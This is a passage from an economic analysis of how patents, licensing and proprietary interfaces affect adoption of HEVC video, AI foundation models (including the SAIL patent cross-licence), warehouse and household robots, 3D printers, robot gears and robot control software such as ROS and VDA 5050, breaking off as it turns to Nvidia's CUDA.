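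This is underuse, because the decoder is already in the chip and leaving it on would add only patent royalties and the risk of a lawsuit. The loss to each user is usually modest, since streaming services can fall back on AVC and software can decode HEVC, though it uses more battery power. Dell's *How to Identify If 4K Video Content Cannot Be Viewed* warns that an owner who connects a 4K monitor to such a laptop may get only high definition, and that installing the codec later does not help. Some users spent weeks looking for a fault, because the only notice was in specification sheets and support pages.

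Both companies confirmed the change without giving a reason, according to TechSpot. Journalists inferred that the companies wanted to avoid rising royalties, but the existing fees are a more likely motive. The coming increase is a poor explanation at least for HP, whose specification sheet (HP, 2024) already listed the decoder as disabled on one ProBook in July 2024, about eighteen months before the 25 per cent increase was first due. The increase also applied only to firms that had not yet signed. If a manufacturer makes a profit of $20 on a cheap laptop, the current total of $0.80 in fees would take 4 per cent of it, for a feature that many office workers never use.

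The choice of models also suggests that the cost per laptop mattered. Disabling the decoder on cheaper models reduces the number of laptops on which the company owes royalties, both to the pools and to any outside patent owner that later demands them. It also limits the damage if such an owner wins an injunction over HEVC, because the company could keep selling the laptops that do not decode it. It does not reduce the number of possible lawsuits, because a company that sells even one model with HEVC still has to deal with every patent owner.

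## Patents on AI foundation models and the Shared AI License Foundation

Developers of foundation models, the large AI models that companies train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, have no price list for patent licences like the one a laptop maker can consult for the HEVC pools. According to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*, no pool or other collective programme was licensing AI patents before April 2026. Developers built and sold their models anyway, and it is far from clear that patents have slowed them.

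There are enough patents to form a thicket. Worldwide filings on machine learning grew by more than 2,000 per cent in ten years, according to figures from the analytics firm Cipher that the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, quoted when it launched. Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, cites Stanford University's estimate that China holds 74 per cent of the AI patents filed between 2010 and 2024. This share overstates the threat to an American developer, because a patent has force only in the country that granted it. A Chinese owner without an American patent cannot stop a company from training and running a model in the United States.

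As with phones, what matters more is how many owners would go to court. So far, few have.

### Why so few owners sue

American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and the Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running such an idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit applied this rule to machine learning in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, a case about scheduling live events and television broadcasts. It held that a company cannot get a patent merely for applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data, but can still get one for improving the machine learning itself.

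A patent must cover something new, so once researchers have described a training method in a paper, nobody else can patent it. But publication does not always leave a method free to use. Google's researchers described the transformer, the design behind most language models, in a 2017 paper, and Google also obtained an American patent on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta still built their models on transformers.

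OpenAI has relied more on secrecy than on patents. A company that keeps its training methods secret may not want to publish them in a patent application. PatentVest, a patent research firm, found that OpenAI filed no patents before mid-2022 and has none on model architecture, pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) or alignment methods. Lumenci's *OpenAI Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counted 58 patents in OpenAI's portfolio.

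Secrecy also protects infringers, because a developer trains its model on its own servers and outsiders see only the inputs and outputs. In January 2026 a Californian company called MITII sued OpenAI over Sora, its text-to-video app. MITII's evidence included a screenshot of Sora's interface producing a video of a dancing man, according to Ex Parte, a legal analytics service. A screenshot can show what a product does, but little about how the model does it. The case was dismissed after 119 days, and MITII cannot sue again over the same claims, PatSnap reports. Such a dismissal can follow either a settlement or a plaintiff's decision to drop the case, so it does not show whether OpenAI paid anything.

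Large developers also have reason not to sue each other over patents. IBM, Meta and Microsoft each own thousands of patents on AI or machine learning, so a rival that sued one of them could expect to be sued in return. Phone makers in the same position licensed their patents to each other.

Model developers have an advantage over phone makers because they do not have to follow a common standard. A phone must implement 5G exactly as specified or it will not connect, but a language model only has to write good text, so a developer who dislikes the price of one training method can often choose another. Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, suggests that AI patents may come to resemble standard-essential patents even without a standards body. That seems premature while developers still have alternatives. The law firm CMS points out in *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026) that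 true standard-essential patents could emerge from the technical standards that European standards bodies are now writing for the EU's AI Act.

Once a developer has trained its model, switching to an alternative architecture means training again at great expense, so a patent owner who waits until then can demand more. Patents on foundation models therefore carry a greater risk of hold-up than of royalty stacking. Owners also have plenty of time to wait, because an American patent normally lasts twenty years from filing.

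### The suits of 2025 and 2026

At least eight patent suits against AI developers and cloud companies, including MITII's, reached American courts between October 2025 and December 2026. In October 2025 Haden Christian Yonce filed a case in Delaware that lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI as parties, according to GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP*. The University of Tennessee's research foundation sued Anthropic in July 2026 over two patents on machine learning inspired by neuroscience, according to Reuters' *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network technology* (2026). Yonce's case had listed Anthropic nine months earlier, although Reuters believed the Tennessee suit was the first patent case against the company.

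*OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reported that Many Worlds 2T Innovations had sued OpenAI over five patents. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reported that a Texas company sued Anthropic on 12 November over patents on attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh how relevant parts of a text are to each other. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) names the company as Flinn and describes a parallel suit against OpenAI. A chatbot wrote that analysis, so the parallel suit needs confirmation.

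The other three suits came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which sued Microsoft twice and Amazon once after May 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* that the latest suit concerns the Adams Bridge Accelerator, a chip in Microsoft's data centres. The chip's design is open source, so MIT could inspect it before suing, which is impossible with a secret training method. Courts are also less likely to invalidate hardware patents as abstract ideas. If patents become a serious cost for AI, chip patents may well be the reason.

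Patent lawyers expect more cases. Robert quotes one who compares the suits to the wave that followed the internet boom, and another who recalls that litigation followed the spread of Wi-Fi and smartphones. They may be right that cases will increase, though patent litigators have an interest in predicting litigation. There are few suits now, whereas BlackBerry alone once faced about 20 a year from patent owners without products.

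Universities brought four of the eight suits, and none came from a rival model developer. A university fits the usual definition of a non-practising entity, an organisation that owns patents but makes no products. Tennessee asked for an injunction as well as damages. After *eBay v. MercExchange* it will have trouble getting one, because an owner that sells no competing model can hardly argue that damages would be inadequate. That limits the scope for hold-up in the United States, though a court could still award large damages. Copyright has so far cost Anthropic more than patents have. On the day Tennessee filed its complaint, a judge approved the company's $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors.

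### What SAIL's members license to each other

On 8 April 2026 Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech announced the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), through which companies license patents on foundation models to each other. The payments company Block and the design-software company Figma also joined, and eBay and TD Bank became board observers.

Each member of SAIL gives every other member a worldwide, royalty-free licence to its patents on foundation models and supporting software, including training software. Members pay a flat fee of $25,000 a year, with discounts for smaller companies. SAIL therefore works more like a multi-party cross-licence than a pool that licenses its members' patents to customers. Nine companies would need 36 separate agreements to cover every pair, but each now signs only one. Because the fee is fixed, it adds nothing to the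 cost of answering another user's question.

The licence does not cover hardware, user applications, user interfaces or versions of a model for a particular domain. For example, Microsoft can train a language model with a method IBM has patented, but it cannot use IBM's chip patents. These exclusions probably made it easier for Genentech to join, since it can share patents on general models and keep those on drug discovery to itself. Membership would do little for a robot maker, because its products combine hardware with a specialised use of a model.

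Members also cannot pass their rights on to anyone else. If a company outside SAIL downloads an open-weight model from Meta, Meta's membership may not protect that company from IBM's patent claims.

#### How many patents?

Press reports differ on how many patents are involved. Scherer writes that the members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI, while Marks & Clerk mentions a reported 20,000 or more. SAIL says in its announcement that members "acquired and filed over 33,000 patent families since 2019", a family being the set of patents that one invention receives in different countries. It says separately that they will license their patents on foundation models, so the 33,000 figure seems to include patents of every kind.

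Scherer's other figures support that reading. The data company LexisNexis estimated for the article that 4.3 per cent of IBM's portfolio would qualify for the SAIL licence, and that IBM would own 60.2 per cent of all qualifying patents. If 33,000 patents qualified, IBM would own nearly 20,000 of them and its whole portfolio would be about 460,000 patents, far more than any company owns.

The same percentages give a rough estimate of the true number of qualifying patents. Microsoft supplies 31.7 per cent of them, which make up 3 per cent of its portfolio, and Anthropic supplies 0.3 per cent. If nearly all the rest belong to Meta, 1.7 per cent of whose portfolio qualifies, then about 3.4 per cent of the members' patents qualify overall. That would be roughly 1,100 of the 33,000 families, with Anthropic owning three or four. The real total could be higher, because the estimates also cover older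 patents and recent filings probably include more AI.

IBM and Microsoft thus contribute more than 90 per cent of the patents and receive very little in return from the other members. Anthropic contributes 41 per cent of its small portfolio and gets access to all of theirs.

### Who stayed out

OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Nvidia, Amazon and xAI have not joined. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Scherer that leading firms want to keep their tools proprietary because they are doing well. Staying out makes sense for Google and Nvidia, which own many AI patents and would give away more than they received. It makes less sense for OpenAI, whose small portfolio would put it in much the same position as Anthropic. OpenAI may not want to commit its future patents, or it may not think IBM or Microsoft is likely to sue.

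Chinese developers have not joined SAIL either. Linda Biel, who manages SAIL, said it had not ruled them out but did not want to admit companies with a history of disregarding intellectual property. Yehua Zhang, a lawyer who practises in China, has proposed that China set up its own sharing arrangement modelled on SAIL. A developer that sold its models in both countries might then need to join both arrangements.

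The more serious gap is that SAIL's licence binds only members, and some patent owners would never want to join. SAIL warned in its announcement that some AI patents will "inevitably" end up with "assertion entities", firms that make their money by enforcing patents. Tennessee, MIT and the Texas company all sued Anthropic or Microsoft after SAIL's launch.

SAIL took its design from the Open Invention Network, which protects Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The network's thousands of members agree not to assert their patents against Linux and related software. In exchange, they receive the same promise from the other members and access to a shared pool of patents. This benefits companies that use Linux, since another member might otherwise sue them. As with SAIL, the promise is worthless to a non-practising entity, which has no products to be sued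 over, and joining would mean giving up its only source of income.

SAIL can still protect its members from patents that other members sell to such firms. In American law, the buyer of a patent generally has to honour licences the seller has already granted, so if IBM sold a patent on a training method to a non-practising entity, the other members should keep their right to use it. Phone makers had no such protection when Nokia transferred its LTE patents to other companies. For patents that never belonged to a member, a developer needs another remedy, such as a company that buys threatening patents before anyone can assert them. John Amster, whose firm runs SAIL, co-founded RPX, one of the best-known companies of this kind.

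### Fear of a thicket

SAIL is good evidence that some large companies worry about a patent thicket, but not that one has slowed them down. Its announcement warns of rising costs and "legal friction" but doesn't name any model that patents delayed or any project that a member abandoned. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, another think tank, told Scherer he suspected that Anthropic might see licensing as one of the things holding it back, but he was guessing as an outsider.

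Joining does not imply much fear of patent disputes either, because membership is cheap. Suppose a dispute costs $3 million, in line with the millions that Scherer says companies typically spend. The $25,000 fee then pays for itself if membership lowers the yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.8 percentage points. IBM and Microsoft also give up the chance to charge other members, but they lose little if they never planned to.

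Spending on AI suggests that patents are not slowing its spread. The research firm Gartner forecast that it would grow by 44 per cent in 2026, to $2.52 trillion. As with phones, patents could still be causing a loss that this growth hides, and the absence of a few small developers would barely change total spending. Any harm is likely to fall mainly on those developers, since Galasso and Schankerman found that patents owned by large firms mainly held back small ones.

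Small developers also have the most to gain from SAIL, since they have few patents to trade and qualify for a discount. If IBM's and Microsoft's patents were blocking them, many would probably have joined. In *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook*, Scherer (2026) reported at the end of May that SAIL was still seeking members, and there appears to have been no news of a tenth member since.

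## Patents on robot hardware

SAIL's licence leaves out hardware, so robot makers must deal with hardware patents themselves. Their infringement is also easier to detect than a model developer's, because anyone can buy a robot and take it apart. In *The GenAI Patent Surge Is Coming for Physical AI*, the law firm Foley & Lardner advises companies to patent features whose copying would be visible in a competitor's product, and to keep secret their training data and how their models work internally.

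### Who owns the patents

Counts of robot patents come mostly from firms that sell patent analysis, and they vary with what each search covers. LexisNexis found more than 26,000 patent families on robot hands and other ways of interacting with objects, on humanlike bodies and walking, and on control and planning. PatentVest (2025) counted about 11,000 families on humanoid robots, held by 794 owners. *When will the humanoid patent wars break out?*, by the consultancies Tech+IP and Own Innovation, counted about 4,000 American, Canadian and European patents and applications on dexterous hands and on training general-purpose robots. These counts are rough at best. A patent on a gripper may matter as much to a surgical robot as to a humanoid. The LexisNexis search also leaves out compact actuators (the motors and gears that move a joint), cameras and other sensors, and batteries, which companies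 often patent as general-purpose parts.

Ownership is widely scattered by any of these counts. PatentVest's figures average 14 patent families per owner, though large companies hold far more. Fanuc and Kawasaki, which make factory robots, are among the ten strongest owners on LexisNexis's list, along with Alphabet, Nvidia, the surgical-robot maker Intuitive Surgical and two Chinese research institutions. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, ranks in the top three for both of the consultancies' categories. Most humanoid start-ups own few patents, so they would have little to trade if a large owner sued. Only one, Sanctuary AI of Canada, made PatentVest's top 20.

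A company that sells humanoids in the United States also has to worry about a very different set of patent owners from one that sells them in China. Inventors in China account for 73 per cent of active patents on humanlike bodies and walking, and inventors in the United States for 5 per cent. But only three of the top 100 owners in the consultancies' American, Canadian and European data are Chinese.

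Robot makers pay for many of these patents only through the price of parts. Under a rule called patent exhaustion, an owner who sells a patented gearbox generally cannot charge the buyer again for using it. This saves the robot maker a negotiation but does not eliminate stacking. Unless rival suppliers keep their prices down, a gearbox supplier and a sensor supplier who each add a markup without regard to the other are in the same position as Cournot's copper and zinc monopolists. Exhaustion also does not protect the robot maker from a patent owner who sold it nothing and claims the design of the whole machine.

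### AutoStore and Ocado

AutoStore, a Norwegian company, made that kind of claim against the British grocery-technology company Ocado. AutoStore's system stacks bins in columns beneath a grid of rails, and robots driving along the top lift out the bins they need. Ocado bought one in 2012 and later developed its own. Judge Hacon's judgment in *Autostore Technology AS v Ocado Group PLC & Ors* (2023) describes the two main British patents as covering a robot that carries the bin in a cavity inside its body. AutoStore's first robots held the bin under an overhanging arm, which made them less stable and limited the weight they could carry.

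AutoStore sued Ocado in Britain and the United States in October 2020, when the American grocer Kroger was already committed to Ocado's technology. The timing created an opportunity for hold-up, since an import ban would have endangered money that Ocado and Kroger had already spent. Ocado's American lawyers said in Todd (2023), *Litigators of the Week*, that the suits came without warning and threatened Ocado's entire technology business. Ocado sued AutoStore in return.

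| Where | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US International Trade Commission | AutoStore, five patents | Three invalid, one not infringed, one dropped |
| England | AutoStore, six patents | Four gone before trial, two revoked |
| Mannheim, Germany | Ocado, a short-term patent-like right | No injunction in December 2021; case continued |
| New Hampshire | Ocado, patents | Settled |
| Virginia | Ocado, monopolisation | Settled |

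AutoStore's patents failed for reasons that had little to do with how similar its robots were to Ocado's. A judge at the U.S. International Trade Commission, which can ban infringing imports, found that Ocado's robots infringed three of the patents. But the commission's *Notice of a Commission Determination to Review in Part* (2022) upheld the finding that those claims were invalid because AutoStore had not described the inventions fully enough. In England, the problem was that AutoStore had disclosed a robot design during a deal in Russia before it applied for its patents. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the court held that under Russian law the people who saw the design had no duty to keep it secret. The Robot Report recounts that the European Patent Office had already invalidated two of the six British patents and that AutoStore had withdrawn two more.

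Ocado and AutoStore settled all their patent litigation on 22 July 2023. Under the terms in Ocado Group's *AutoStore and Ocado Settle All Patent Litigation* (2023), AutoStore agreed to pay Ocado £200 million over two years. Each company licensed its pre-2020 patents to the other, and both could keep selling their existing products. Ocado kept exclusive rights to its "single space" robot. AutoStore may not make or use a robot of that type anywhere Ocado has patent protection, according to Das's *Ocado And AutoStore Settle Litigation*.

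#### Did warehouses wait?

The dispute does not seem to have slowed either company's deployments. AutoStore's revenue grew by 79.8 per cent in 2021 (AutoStore, *Annual Report 2021*) and by 78.1 per cent in 2022, to $583.5 million, and it had sold more than 1,150 systems by then (AutoStore, 2023). Ocado opened 12 sites for retailers in 2022, bringing its total to 23 (Ocado Group, 2023). The average capacity it had running for clients rose by another 25 per cent in 2023 (Ocado Group, *Full year results for the 53 weeks ended 3 December 2023*, 2024).

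AutoStore's growth fell to 10.6 per cent in 2023, but that was the year the dispute ended. AutoStore's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) attributes the slowdown to inflation, which made customers slower to commit to new projects. Ocado's later trouble in America was also commercial, as Kroger closed three of its automated warehouses because the network fell short of financial expectations, according to Transport Topics' *Ocado Gets $350 Million From Kroger for Warehouse Closures*. Online shopping boomed during the pandemic, so both companies might have grown even faster without the lawsuits, but there is no sign that the lawsuits made customers hold back.

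Even so, AutoStore put the cost of the dispute at $28.8 million in 2022 and, with the settlement, $252.6 million in 2023, or 39 per cent of that year's revenue. Like other lump sums, this cost should not raise the price of the next robot, but a bill of that size could easily bankrupt a start-up.

Patents may also have slowed adoption less visibly, by limiting the number of companies that sell such systems. AutoStore's gross margin in 2023 was 67.8 per cent, so each $100 of sales cost it about $32 to supply. Its chief executive credited the patent portfolio with keeping its products exclusive. If so, customers were paying for a single owner's market power. That is a different problem from royalty stacking, and a patent pool would not solve it.

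### iRobot's victories

iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, had more success in court than AutoStore and a much worse outcome. In an earlier case at the trade commission, Black & Decker, Bissell and iLife settled, and the commission issued orders against the companies that remained, according to R Street Institute's *Final Determination*.

iRobot then brought a case against its American competitor SharkNinja over five patents. It dropped one, and the commission found no violation of three others. In March 2023 the commission barred infringing SharkNinja robots from import on the strength of the remaining patent, which expired on 24 July 2024. The order had lasted 16 months. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Notice of Commission Decision to Vacate the Portion of Its Final Determination* (2024) then cancelled it.

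By that time iRobot was in decline. Its revenue had peaked at nearly $1.6 billion in 2021, and the company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Picea, its Chinese manufacturer and main lender, took it over the following month, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*. iRobot's co-founder, Colin Angle, told Fortune (2025) that Chinese rivals had taken its market share with the help of a protected home market. American tariffs on goods from Vietnam, where iRobot made most of its devices for the United States, added $23 million to its costs in 2025, according to Financier Worldwide's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy*.

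iRobot's patents could delay particular products from particular companies, but they could not stop competitors from designing other robot vacuums. Nor could an American patent do anything about sales in China. The patents may have helped at home, where iRobot still had 42 per cent of the market when it filed for bankruptcy, by the figure in Liebergall (2025), *Roomba bites the dust*. But Roomba was also the best-known brand, and it is hard to separate the two.

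### What happens when patents run out

Expiry affects every patent, on a date known in advance, while lawsuits involve only the patents that somebody chooses to fight over. 3D printers are the usual example of expiry. They are similar to robots, since a desktop printer uses motors to move a tool along programmed paths.

Stratasys held the main patent on fused deposition, a 3D-printing method in which a heated nozzle lays down melted plastic one layer at a time. In early 2009 the company's cheapest printer cost about $15,000. The patent expired that October, and within a few years hobbyists could buy a printer for under $1,000. The consultancy Wohlers Associates counted a few hundred desktop printers sold in 2008 and more than 70,000 in 2013.

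The patent's expiry explains only part of that. The RepRap project, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer began at the University of Bath in 2005, had already published free designs for a printer that could make many of its own parts. Cheap hobbyist circuit boards had become available at about the same time. The start-up MakerBot was selling a $750 kit several months before the patent lapsed. These printers were also cruder than Stratasys's, so the fall in price overstates how much cheaper a printer of the same quality became. The expiry probably mattered most to companies that wanted to invest in mass production without the risk of a lawsuit.

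Stratasys still had later patents, including one on the heated chamber that keeps a part from warping as it cools. Desktop manufacturers mostly left the chamber out and used plastics that warp less. Stratasys sued the printer seller Afinia in 2013 and the Chinese manufacturer Bambu Lab in 2024, but by then desktop printers were common. The remaining patents were not truly complementary, because a manufacturer could sell a useful printer without them.

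An important patent on laser sintering, which fuses powder with a laser, expired in early 2014, and journalists predicted another boom. But expiry made little difference to price while the machines remained expensive to build, since they need a powerful laser and careful handling of hot powder. When the start-up Formlabs began selling a relatively cheap one in 2021, it cost about $18,500.

#### A gear that anyone may copy

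Strain-wave gears, used in many robot arms' joints, are an even clearer case of a bottleneck that outlasted its patent. A motor spins too fast to drive an elbow directly, so the joint needs a compact gear to slow the motion down. In a strain-wave gear, the motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup with teeth on the outside. The plug bends the cup so its teeth mesh with those of a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each full turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth, so the motor must turn 100 times to turn the joint once.

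The American inventor Walton Musser received the basic patent in 1959, and it expired in 1976. Yet Harmonic Drive Systems of Japan and its German affiliate continued to supply most of the high-precision gears in robots for decades. The cup is very hard to make well. It bends twice with every turn of the motor, or 6,000 times a minute at 3,000 revolutions per minute, and must do so for years without cracking or loosening. That requires suitable steel, careful heat treatment and very accurate teeth.

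Patents may have contributed a little. Harmonic Drive patented a better tooth shape in the late 1980s, and Chinese competitors such as Leaderdrive became serious suppliers only after that protection ended in the 2000s. But the basic gear had been free to copy for a generation by then, so manufacturing skill is the better explanation. Galasso and Schankerman found that striking down mechanical patents had no significant effect on later invention, which fits this explanation. Pooling patents would not help a robot maker that is short of good gears.

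### Will humanoid makers sue each other?

Humanoid robots have only recently begun to sell in quantity. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025, mostly from China, and another firm, TrendForce, forecast more than 50,000 for 2026. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, launched a small humanoid in July 2025 at $5,900. LexisNexis reports that UBTECH, another Chinese company, increased its revenue from full-size humanoids from about $5.1 million in 2024 to $119.2 million in 2025.

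No humanoid maker appears to have brought a major patent suit against another so far. Tesla sued a former engineer and his start-up over robot hands in 2025, but it accused them of taking trade secrets. Tech+IP and Own Innovation expect humanoids to follow smartphones, where the lawsuits came once sales grew rapidly. Foley & Lardner also says companies are now building up patents before an expected rise in enforcement. All three firms sell advice on patents, so they have a reason to warn of lawsuits.

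However, it makes financial sense for patent owners to wait for sales to grow before suing. Suppose a patent earns a 1 per cent royalty and a lawsuit costs $3 million. The royalty on UBTECH's humanoid revenue would have been $51,000 in 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025. On ten times the 2025 revenue, it would be $12 million a year. The owner of an American patent can claim damages for infringement up to six years before it sues, so it loses little by waiting. The absence of lawsuits today is therefore weak evidence that the patents are harmless.

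A competitor may sue earlier because it wants customers more than royalties. AutoStore sued Ocado while both businesses were still growing quickly. If humanoid robots follow the same path as smartphones, their royalties may stay low, as phone royalties did despite lawsuits around the world.

Where a patent owner sues will make a large difference. The American trade commission does not have to apply the *eBay* limits on injunctions and can ban imports, which is a serious threat to humanoids made in China. But the owner must show that it has an American industry to protect, and its patents can easily fail, as AutoStore's case shows. Ocado's lawyers told Todd that injunctions are the more common remedy in Britain and Germany. Since 2023 owners have also been able to sue in the Unified Patent Court, whose rulings cover many EU countries, but if the court finds a patent invalid, the owner loses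 it in all of them.

A patent owner who wanted to stop a factory in China from making humanoids for Chinese customers would have to enforce a Chinese patent in a Chinese court, often against a local company. An American company that had patented its robot's knee only in the United States might keep a Chinese humanoid with the same knee out of American warehouses, but Chinese warehouses could still buy it.

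## Drivers and control software for robots and AI chips

A robot maker can use software to control what buyers do with its machines, even without a patent. Even where patent exhaustion stops it from charging twice for an arm, it can charge separately for the software that lets another company's program move the arm.

That software includes drivers. When an AI controller commands a robot's elbow to turn to 30 degrees, the driver converts the command into the message format that the arm's control cabinet accepts, sends it, and reports back the joint's actual position and any faults. A driver for an AI chip moves numbers into the chip's memory and starts calculations on them.

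A maker can withhold this connection by keeping the message format secret. Copyright stops other companies from copying its driver, and a licence contract can add further limits, such as a ban on using the driver with other hardware. The control cabinet can also reject any program that lacks a licence key. Celera similarly controlled its gene data by restricting access and using contracts.

### Three arms and one controller

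A factory that wants one AI controller to run arms from ABB, FANUC and KUKA faces three programming languages (RAPID, Karel and KRL), which *Hiding task-oriented programming complexity* (2023) describes as proprietary and incompatible. The controller can avoid most of this problem by sending motion commands from outside, but each maker has its own software options for that.

FANUC's *Robot Operating System Interface (ROS 2)* lists three software options: one for motion commands, one for status messages, and one that serves as the licence and lets the driver connect. Intrinsic's *KUKA RSI setup* uses two on a KUKA arm, one for real-time motion and one for slower status information. ABB's option for outside control is Externally Guided Motion. A factory with arms from all three companies therefore needs at least six options, as well as a licence for the AI controller. Adding a camera can require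 more. Pickit's *Robot integration downloads* lists another FANUC option that Pickit's vision system needs, and a second one for arms with American settings.

The drivers also come on different terms. KUKA's has a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, according to ROS Index's *kuka_drivers*. FANUC's is free to download, but its core comes only in compiled form, so the factory's engineers cannot easily change it.

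Engineers also have to make the hardware and software work together. PickNik, which sells robot control software, requires a recent KUKA control cabinet with particular software versions and two network connections, so an older arm may need a new cabinet. KUKA's real-time option exchanges messages every 4 or 12 milliseconds, and the arm stops if the outside computer's replies arrive late too often.

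There is no good count of the hours that incompatible interfaces add. *The Robots Nobody Bought*, an essay in the newsletter The Body Problem, describes an integrator (a firm that fits robots into factories) spending three weeks teaching a robot to find a customer's part. At 40 hours a week and three weeks per arm, three arms would take 360 hours. This figure is only an illustration, and the robots would need much of this teaching even if every interface were open.

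The options are probably a small part of the total cost. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that integration can cost up to four times as much as the equipment. Suppose each arm costs $50,000 and each of the six options costs $3,000. The options then make up about 2 per cent of the total if integration costs four times as much as the arms, and about 6 per cent if it costs the same.

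### How much integration holds robots back

Robots are much more common in large firms than in small ones, as one would expect if integration is a large fixed cost. The Body Problem reports that 1.3 per cent of American firms and 8.3 per cent of manufacturers used robots in a 2023 federal survey. Among firms that considered robots relevant to their business, about 19 per cent of those with one to four employees used them, compared with 79 per cent of those with at least 25,000, though the latter group is small. The gap was much narrower for specialised software, at 78 and 92 per cent.

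Few surveys measure incompatibility directly. Acemoglu and colleagues used a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms, which listed "too expensive" and "not applicable" as reasons for not adopting robots but did not list incompatible equipment. Half of the firms without robots said robots were not applicable to them, and 7 per cent said they were too expensive. A firm that gave up on robots because they were incompatible with its equipment could have chosen either answer.

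Statistics Canada has asked firms about difficulties with integration. *Robotics Technologies Adoption* (Chatti, Di Marco and Li, 2024) found that 19.5 per cent of firms with robots rated integration with existing systems, standards and processes as a significant obstacle, while 25.2 per cent had trouble recruiting qualified staff. The integration figure excludes firms that gave up, because it covers only those that adopted robots. For advanced technologies as a whole, Statistics Canada reports that 34.7 per cent of non-adopters cited difficulty with integration.

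Most robot buyers pay an integrator to deal with the problem. Békés, Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025), in *Integrators and Robot Adoption*, traced sales between Hungarian firms and found that 95 per cent of robot adopters bought through integrators. Stieler (2026), in *Report finds that while 500k+ robots were installed last year*, calls integrators the real bottleneck in deployment, though he runs a consultancy that studies them.

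The largest estimate of potential savings comes from Link, Oliver and O'Connor (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Technology Infrastructure Needs for Advanced Manufacturing*, a study for the American government's standards institute. They interviewed 84 experts and estimated that meeting six technical needs would save manufacturers almost $40 billion a year, or 5 per cent of shop-floor production costs. Interoperability was only one of the six, which also included better sensing and safer work near people, so the total provides little evidence of how much closed interfaces cost manufacturers.

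#### Closed rights or technical variety?

Machines can be incompatible even when nobody withholds a licence. *A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (2026) describes two projects in which a robot had to work with conventional sewing machines, welding stations and suction tables for making denim. Many such machines are old and have few or no digital connections. The engineers had to build the missing interfaces, and a licence from the sewing-machine makers would not have spared them that work.

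Robot makers sometimes keep their interfaces different from competitors' on purpose. Sanneman, Fourie and Shah (2020), in *The State of Industrial Robotics*, interviewed nine European robot makers, manufacturers and research institutes. One large robot maker said that competing arms now have much the same hardware and that interfaces set the companies apart. Its customers wanted a common interface, but it found the investment hard to justify. Another said that robot suppliers do not want to standardise.

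Customers add to the variety too. One large manufacturer had built its own software layer over its robots' different languages and told Sanneman and colleagues that it would not switch to a common standard without a push from outside. Another interviewee counted 17 to 20 communication protocols in use and said that each maker of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that coordinate machines on a production line, had its own.

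A shared interface may also leave out useful robot functions. KUKA and Yaskawa each have their own way for a PLC to command their arms. According to *Planning Method for Skill-Based Control of Robots Using a PLC* (2026), a neutral alternative called the Standard Robot Command Interface works on only one type of industrial network, and only Siemens supports it on PLCs. It also cannot command motions that follow a smooth curve or respond to force, which an arm may need to polish a surface or push a plug into a socket.

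### ROS and VDA 5050

The Robot Operating System (ROS), which the Californian laboratory Willow Garage began developing in 2007, is free software for building robot programs. Despite its name, it runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Programs exchange messages in common formats, so a motion planner can produce a path for any arm, which the arm's driver then translates. If ten machines all use different protocols, a common format reduces the number of translators needed to connect them all from 45, one for each pair, to ten.

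ROS-Industrial, a project that adapts ROS for factories, started in 2012. ROS-Industrial's *ROS 2 Industrial Robot Drivers* lists drivers that ABB and Yaskawa helped develop. Volunteers wrote the older driver for FANUC arms, but FANUC now supplies its own for its collaborative robots. KUKA's driver was updated in November 2026. Robot makers have evidently decided that supporting ROS helps them sell arms. They still keep control, since FANUC's driver cannot connect unless the customer has the licence option.

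Reliability has also limited the use of ROS. In 2020 a carmaker told Sanneman and colleagues that ROS was not yet robust enough for industrial production, though it hoped the second version would be. A factory that runs around the clock loses money whenever a robot stops, so it may prefer a closed interface that the robot maker supports.

Mobile robots have come closer to a common interface with VDA 5050, which lets one control system direct vehicles from different makers. The system sends each vehicle waypoints and tasks, and the vehicle reports its position, battery level and faults. The German car industry association VDA and the machinery makers' association VDMA released version 3.0 in April (VDA, 2026). It lets robots with more autonomy plan their own routes between waypoints, while the control system marks out closed or one-way zones.

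Anyone can use the VDA 5050 interface without paying a licence fee. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), which supervised its technical development, says buyers adopt it to avoid depending on one supplier, and robot makers adopt it to reach customers who already own other brands. Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* describes a test in April 2024 in which eight robots from different manufacturers shared a floor. The Danish manufacturer MiR sells an adapter for its robots. There seems to be no public count of the warehouses that use the interface, so its effect on adoption is unknown.

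Carmakers buy many mobile robots, which probably gave their association the influence to bring suppliers together. The need is also greater than with robot arms, because vehicles from two makers may meet in the same aisle, while two arms can work for years in separate cages. Free permission reduces the engineering work, but KIT acknowledges that each new vehicle still needs onboarding.

### Nvidia's terms

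One company, Nvidia, owns most of the important software for AI chips. Developers have used its CUDA platform since 2007 to write programs for its graphics processors (GPUs), and much AI software depends on CUDA.

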